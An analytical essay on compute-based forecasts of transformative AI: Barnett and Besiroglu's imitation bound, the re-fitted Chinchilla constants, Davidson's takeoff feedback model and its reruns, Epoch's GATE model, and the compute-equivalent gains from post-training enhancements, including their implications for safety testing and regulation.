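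From the start, Barnett thought the method would most likely be useless for forecasting. His own central estimate in the first post was 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms. In a later comment on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, he put it at around 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take three orders of magnitude.

### Text loss and scientific skill

Hoffmann and colleagues trained their models mostly on web pages, books and news. The scaling law's constants may differ for scientific papers, and a model can lower its average loss by learning more about everything except science. Barnett listed this among the method's weaknesses, saying that we may learn little about a model's abilities from its loss alone and might need benchmark results.

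Experience with OpenAI's GPT models supports that worry. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and that each was a very noticeable improvement. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a 70-fold increase in compute less than doubles the length of text over which a model passes for human.

It may be possible to predict performance without using loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple power law links training compute directly to the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks, provided the ratio of tokens to parameters is fixed. But this method needs a benchmark on which models already have some success. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* makes the general point that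 extrapolating past performance is more reliable for tasks AI can already do to some minimal standard, which in 2023 did not include original research.

Several readers objected that research is more than writing papers. They argued that scientists run experiments because reading cannot tell them whether an idea is true, that a short paper may rest on months of thought that never reaches the page, and that important papers matter partly because they differ from earlier ones. Barnett had argued that a truly good, non-fraudulent paper must come from a process that carries out all the steps of research. In the discussion he conceded much of the objection. He said his real aim was to predict when models could reason reliably over long sequences, and he called it questionable to assume that transformative AI would follow. He did not concede the point about novelty, pointing out that GPT-3.5 already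 wrote original poems.

I think the deeper difficulty lies in the judge.

A judge with a slowdown of 53 picks up about 2% of the available evidence. Missing the other 98% is harmless if it consists only of word frequencies and style, but if it includes subtle errors of reasoning, a model could fool the judge and still be a poor scientist. The definition of k-performance allows a judge with unlimited time and tools. Such a judge would catch those errors, but would also have a slowdown much closer to 1, which would push the training requirement far above 10³⁵.

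Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who commented on the draft, also had doubts about the judge. In his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, he called the approach elegant, recommended publishing it, and wondered why nobody had thought of it for the reports Open Philanthropy had commissioned. He doubted the constant slowdown, because people who knew they were updating too slowly could correct for it. He expected them to misread some of the evidence instead. He also pointed out that one glaring mistake could expose a model that otherwise wrote almost perfectly, as badly drawn hands had exposed image generators.

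Such mistakes are a bigger problem than Sempere suggests. Training loss penalises a model much more for failing to expect what people write than for occasionally writing what no person would. But the judge reads the model's text, so the relevant quantity is the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(q‖p). The two divergences are about equal when the model is very close to the human, but one absurd sentence can make KL(q‖p) much larger.

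Sempere was also unsure about treating language as ergodic, which roughly means that one long enough sample contains all the language's patterns. He suspected that texts containing new discoveries might break this assumption. Overall, he thought the simplifications were reasonable and described the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

Liu made a rough estimate of the slowdown using an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a bot. Players were right 60–70% of the time after about 30 to 50 tokens, which implies a slowdown of 5 to 14, well below Epoch's median. The players were not trained experts, who would presumably need even fewer tokens. But the result is weak evidence, because the game used several bots and Liu had a compute estimate only for GPT-4.

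### The scaling law and its re-estimate

Going from Chinchilla to 10³⁵ FLOP extends the scaling law across eleven orders of magnitude. Epoch found that the law's constants were wrong even for the original data. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have DeepMind's results, so in *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered 245 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. They excluded five outliers and fitted the same formula to the other 240.

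| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

DeepMind had rounded β to 0.28 in its paper, which was enough to make the fit poor. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting program had also stopped too early because they averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The old constants implied an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla with 20. The new constants imply about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's two other methods.

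In the worked example, the new constants lower the requirement from about 10³⁵ to 3 × 10³² FLOP. The rounding accounts for only a factor of two, and the early stop accounts for most of the rest. Putting the five outliers back would lower the requirement by another factor of about 20. When Convergence Analysis tried the new constants in Epoch's notebook, the median date moved from 2054 to 2044. The notebook uses somewhat different assumptions from the web page. The change log ends before the re-estimate, and the page still lists the old constants.

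The uncertainty in E may matter even more. Besiroglu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.03 nats, about seven times the 0.0044 nats that are supposed to separate a transformative model from perfect imitation. One of Barnett's commenters argued that E is only the limit for one type of model on one dataset and has no necessary connection to the entropy of language. Barnett replied that the two should be equal for a flexible enough type of model, but accepted that real models might fall short, for instance because they can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

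The form of the law is also unsettled. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla form with a newer formula on several collections of training runs. In one collection, the two predict about equally well far outside the fitted range when fitted to all the runs, but the Chinchilla form has about six times the newer formula's error when both are fitted to a more limited selection. A good fit to today's models is therefore not enough to choose the formula for a forecast that extends the law by eleven orders of magnitude.

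### Reasoning models

The method also assumes that models become more capable by getting better at predicting human text. Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which go through a further stage of reinforcement learning. In that stage, the developer rewards the model for reaching correct answers, whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. This can make a model much better at mathematics without making it any harder to tell from a human mathematician. The Chinchilla law describes only the loss from the first stage of training, so it does not account for this improvement.

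Barnett and Besiroglu's bound still holds despite this, because they always allowed for routes that need less compute than imitation. But the bound becomes looser, and Epoch's 5/7 adjustment, chosen in 2023, can't reflect how much. Like Cotra's requirement, the bound leaves out test-time compute, which reasoning models use heavily. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, compared with 2.6× for total computing capacity.

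## Epoch's work with Tom Davidson on takeoff and post-training enhancements

The forecasts by Cotra and by Barnett and Besiroglu treat AI as the result of trends in money, chips and algorithms. In his 2023 report on takeoff speeds, Davidson added the effect of AI on chips and algorithms. AI that can do part of the work of designing them speeds up their progress, which brings the next AI sooner. He wanted to know how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work, measured by its economic value, to AI that could do all of it.

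Davidson wrote the report at Open Philanthropy and chose the inputs. According to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch's staff coded the model, ran the simulations for the report, and built a website with a full mathematical description. Visitors can adjust the inputs and see how the forecast changes. The site also shows a Monte Carlo analysis of 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs, and a second version with lower compute requirements.

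Davidson also cites Epoch's estimates that algorithmic efficiency in image recognition doubled every ten months and that FLOP per dollar doubled every two and a half years.

### How the loop works

Davidson started from Cotra's report, in which algorithms and hardware improve at rates she had set in advance. He made those rates depend on research effort, using a standard formula from the economics of growth. For software it looks like this:

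growth rate of S = θ × R^λ / S^φ

S is the efficiency of algorithms, R is research effort, and θ, λ and φ are constants. More effort speeds up progress, but each gain makes the next one harder to find, since researchers pick the easy ideas first. If effort grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows λ/φ times as fast as effort. Davidson's value for this ratio was 1.25, so each doubling of effort eventually yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

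The full model runs in a loop:

1. Companies spend money on chips, hardware research and software research.
2. The research improves FLOP per dollar and algorithms, so the effective compute of the largest training run grows.
3. A larger run produces AI that can do more tasks. If there is enough compute to run it, AI takes those tasks over and people move to the ones that remain.
4. Some of the tasks are in hardware and software research, so research effort rises and step 2 goes faster.
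5. Once AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, investors "wake up" to its potential and spending grows faster as well.

Davidson argues for the last step by saying that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy. At the time, annual research spending was only about $100 billion for hardware and $20 billion for AI software.

In this model, AI "can do" a task if using it would be profitable and would take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. The model therefore forecasts what AI is capable of, and adoption could lag by years.

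Davidson's best guess was that AGI would need 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that AI able to do 20% of tasks would need 10,000 times less. The program calculates the other thresholds from these two numbers.

| Share of cognitive tasks AI could do | Effective FLOP for training |
|---|---:|
| Start of automation | 10³⁰ |
| 5% | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ |
| 20% | 10³² |
| 50% | 5 × 10³³ |
| 100% | 10³⁶ |

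The 10,000-fold gap is a judgement based on conflicting evidence. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, which suggests that a modest increase in scale can greatly increase ability. But AI is much better at some tasks than at others. It does well where training data is plentiful or answers are easy to check, so it might automate a fifth of the economy long before it could automate the rest.

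He expected the gap to take about three years to cross. He gave a 15% chance that it would take less than one year and a 40% chance that it would take more than five.

Most of that speed comes from the loop. If effective compute grew at a constant 2.5× a year, roughly its rate at the start of the original model, it would take ten years to grow 10,000-fold. Doing so in three years requires average growth of more than 20-fold a year. AI labour and the surge in investment account for the faster growth.

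### The 2025 rerun

In Crox's rerun, Epoch's newer growth rates alone moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. At those rates, effective compute grows about 12× a year, which would close the 10,000-fold gap in under four years even without any feedback.

Crox also lowered the compute requirement, working up from existing models. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1, had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so going from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over five. Full automation would then need about 2 × 10³² FLOP, several thousand times less than Davidson's figure. With both changes, the model reaches full automation in late 2028.

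The loop affects this date much less than it affected Davidson's. Growth of 12× a year would close the remaining gap in just under five years, so full automation would come in late 2029 even without any help from AI. The loop mainly adds a burst of progress around full automation, when algorithms become six or seven orders of magnitude more efficient within two years.

Crox did not expect growth to continue at 12×, because training runs would soon cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He moved to a spreadsheet for his own forecast and let growth slow down in most cases. Full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028 in his central scenario, 2026 in the aggressive one and 2035 in the conservative one, with a mean of 2030.

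The 2.5% looks like the weakest number here, and Crox admits that it is hard to ground in data. He relied partly on METR's tests, in which AI agents did about as well on research engineering problems as people given roughly four hours. But the date is not very sensitive to this number. If the true share were 1%, the requirement would be about five times higher, and if it were 10%, about three times lower. With growth of 12× a year, neither change would move the date by as much as a year.

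### A fault in the curve

One critic who read the program's code found its method of calculating the thresholds odd. The code uses the seventh root of the gap as its unit, and places the 20% threshold seven units below AGI and the 5% threshold nine and a half units below.

Suppose someone thinks the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than Davidson thought, but keeps his figure for 20% of tasks. The AGI requirement rises to 10³⁹ FLOP and the gap to 10⁷, so each unit grows from 3.7 to 10. The 5% threshold then falls from 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹. Raising the requirement for the last tasks has therefore cut the compute needed for the early ones by a factor of about twelve, and investors in the model "wake up" two and a half years sooner. When the critic rewrote the code to hold the lower thresholds fixed, the effect disappeared.

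The same critic questions one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. In the model, a wider gap brings useful AI sooner, which speeds up research. Shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by about three years. But this result assumes one input changes while the others stay fixed. If takeoff is slow because AI is hard to fit into real work, it will probably be hard to fit into research too, and AGI could come later.

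That is a good objection to using the model for the order of events before AGI. It is a weaker objection to the dates in Crox's version, which follow mostly from the trends.

### GATE

In March 2025 Epoch released a larger economic model of its own. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, kept Davidson's link between effective compute and the share of tasks AI can do, and borrowed his idea of a gap. They replaced his uneven thresholds with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

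share of tasks = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log(C/C₀) / log(T/C₀)

Here f₀ is the share already automated, C is effective compute, C₀ is the level of effective compute at which automation starts to rise, and T is the level required for full automation. Raising T without changing C₀ makes every later level of automation harder to reach.

C also includes some of the compute a model uses when it runs. Erdil and colleagues assume that 10 to 100 times more running compute can substitute for 10 times more training compute, up to a limit. A model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP and given 100 times the usual running compute could then match one trained with 10³¹ FLOP.

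Davidson had set the growth of investment by hand, with one rate before investors recognize AI's potential and another after. GATE instead uses a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to make people as well off as possible over time. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly what each investment will yield.

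With the default settings, the model's planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch AI's announcement, *GATE* (2025), calls this unrealistic and advises against treating the model's results as precise predictions. It also reports simulated economic growth of 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year while automation is under way.

Growth is this fast even though the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest. Erdil and colleagues give an example with slightly weaker bottlenecks than their default. If a third of all tasks had unlimited labour, total output would rise to only 2.25 times its old level, because the other two-thirds would still need people.

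Epoch AI has since described GATE as the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knows of, but left calibrating it with real-world data for future work. For now, the model is more useful for studying how investment and automation affect each other than for predicting the timing of either.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's dissent

GATE's developers disagreed about when full automation would come. A week after the release, two of them, Erdil and Barnett, debated the question on Epoch's podcast in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?* (2025). In April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu, who had just left for Mechanize, discussed their timelines with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Erdil expected that around 2045 AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does, and Besiroglu expected this about five years earlier.

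Both reason from compute, as Davidson does, but they think more abilities are missing. Besiroglu counted nine or ten orders of magnitude of growth in training compute over the previous decade, with a major new ability, such as playing complex games or using language, appearing about once every three orders of magnitude. He thought training compute could grow by another three or four orders of magnitude before AI took up a sizeable share of world output. At the old rate, that would bring roughly one more ability, but he could name several that AI might still need, including staying coherent over very long tasks.

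They also objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers improve AI faster and faster. Besiroglu compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion", since changes in farming, transport, law and finance also mattered.

His technical objection concerns the software part of Davidson's loop. Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, so research effort R grows in proportion to efficiency S. Substituting S for R in the formula above makes the growth rate proportional to S^(λ−φ). Progress keeps accelerating if λ/φ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Davidson's value of 1.25 is only slightly above 1, and Besiroglu said that the estimates for AI and other software were ambiguous.

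Even that calculation assumes that research requires only thinking. Besiroglu argued that it also requires experiments, which take compute. As evidence, he pointed out that progress in AI algorithms sped up at the same time as the growth in compute, that most important innovations come from laboratories with many chips, and that several of those innovations, including the transformer, were ways of using hardware better.

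Patel replied that correlation does not show causation, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. He also cited an informal survey in which AI researchers guessed that with a thirtieth of the compute they would still make a third of the progress. Erdil answered that researchers with little compute still benefit from discoveries others make with more, and that nobody had seen what happens when a whole industry has only a thirtieth of the compute.

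Besiroglu admitted that neither side had good data. But the point matters a great deal for the burst of progress in Crox's rerun, because GATE's default settings cap all software progress after 2025 at four or five orders of magnitude, which rules out a jump of six or seven.

Erdil and Besiroglu expect explosive economic growth, but they think it will come from automation across the whole economy, with chip production and data collection growing alongside software. Besiroglu, however, thought an explosion from software alone was quite likely if AGI arrived by 2027, because there would have been little time to add compute, so most of the progress would have come from better algorithms.

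### Improving a model after training

Davidson's takeoff report had identified another way to reach AGI sooner. If training AGI took as much compute as he expected, by about 2035 there would be enough hardware to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best existing models. Developers could use some of that hardware to get more out of each model, for instance by having it attempt a problem many times. He thought this could easily bring AGI forward by five years.

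In December 2023 he published a study of such techniques with Jean-Stanislas Denain of UC Berkeley, Pablo Villalobos of Epoch and Guillem Bas of the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, divide post-training enhancements into five kinds:

- Tools let a model use things like a calculator or a web browser.
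- Prompting changes the text a model receives, for example by asking it to reason step by step.
- Scaffolding is a program around the model that breaks up tasks, stores memories and passes information between copies.
- Solution choice means generating many answers and picking the best.
- Data enhancements produce better material for fine-tuning, a short round of extra training.

Each technique helps with different tasks, and ten points on a mathematics test are not comparable with ten points on a quiz, so the study converts every gain into training compute. For a model trained with compute C, it measures performance with the enhancement, then estimates C′, the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without it. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improves performance on that test as much as using five times the training compute would.

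One case is a method that OpenAI researchers tried on school mathematics problems in 2021. They had a version of GPT-3 write 100 solutions to each problem, and a second copy, fine-tuned as a "verifier", rated them and chose the best. With this help, a model with about 6 billion parameters beat a 175-billion-parameter model that had only ordinary fine-tuning. Both had trained on 300 billion tokens, so the larger one had used about 26 times as much compute. The gain is more than 26 because the small model did better than the large one rather than just matching it.

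The verifier's training data came to 150 million tokens (7,500 problems × 100 solutions × 200 tokens), or 0.05% of the amount used in the original training. But running the system took about 200 times as much compute as generating a single answer.

Most of the enhancements in the study have a gain above 5, and many are above 20.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, share of training compute | Running cost |
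|---|---|---:|---:|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none in translation | 0.1% | 1× |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10× |
| LATS, a scaffold for agents | Over 10 on programming | None | 80× |
| Verifier | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science; over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | 1× |
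| InstructGPT (training on human feedback) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1× |

The largest estimates are the least reliable. InstructGPT's estimated gain of 3,900 is based on human ratings, which its training was designed to raise. A very large gain can also mean that extra training compute barely improves scores on the test in question. Extrapolating from a few data points, the researchers estimated a gain of 1.2 million on one mathematics test from training on cleaned papers and using majority voting, a figure they considered implausible. For some tasks, such as running a chemistry experiment, no gain can be calculated because a language model without tools can't do them at any size.

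The estimates also have subtler biases. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running their own experiments, and the researchers who published those results had reason to choose tests that favored their methods. Some of the large models used for comparison had also been trained on too little data for their size, which made them easier to beat. The gains from step-by-step reasoning were smaller when Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models.

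These problems make it hard to add the gains to a forecast of effective compute. A fivefold gain on every task would equal about eight months of growth at 12× a year, or 21 months at 2.5×. But most enhancements help only with some tasks, and the researchers expect combined gains to be smaller than the product of the separate ones.

The low costs also exclude the cost of training the underlying models, and many enhancements work only on models that are already large. Besiroglu made a similar point when Patel suggested that reasoning had turned out to be easy because it took so little extra compute. Besiroglu said that it looks easy now, but in 2015 nobody had the trained models, data or hardware to build on.

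The main consequence for safety testing is that a model may become more dangerous after its developer has tested it. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and treating the result as a lower bound. They also suggest that developers leave a "safety buffer" by applying protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy included such a buffer by counting a task as passed if the model succeeded one time in ten, and by setting the warning threshold at passing half the tasks.

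Enhancements that need little compute also weaken regulation that covers only large training runs. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original training compute, so many more people can afford to improve a leading model than to train one, and a regulator who monitors only large clusters of chips would not notice them.
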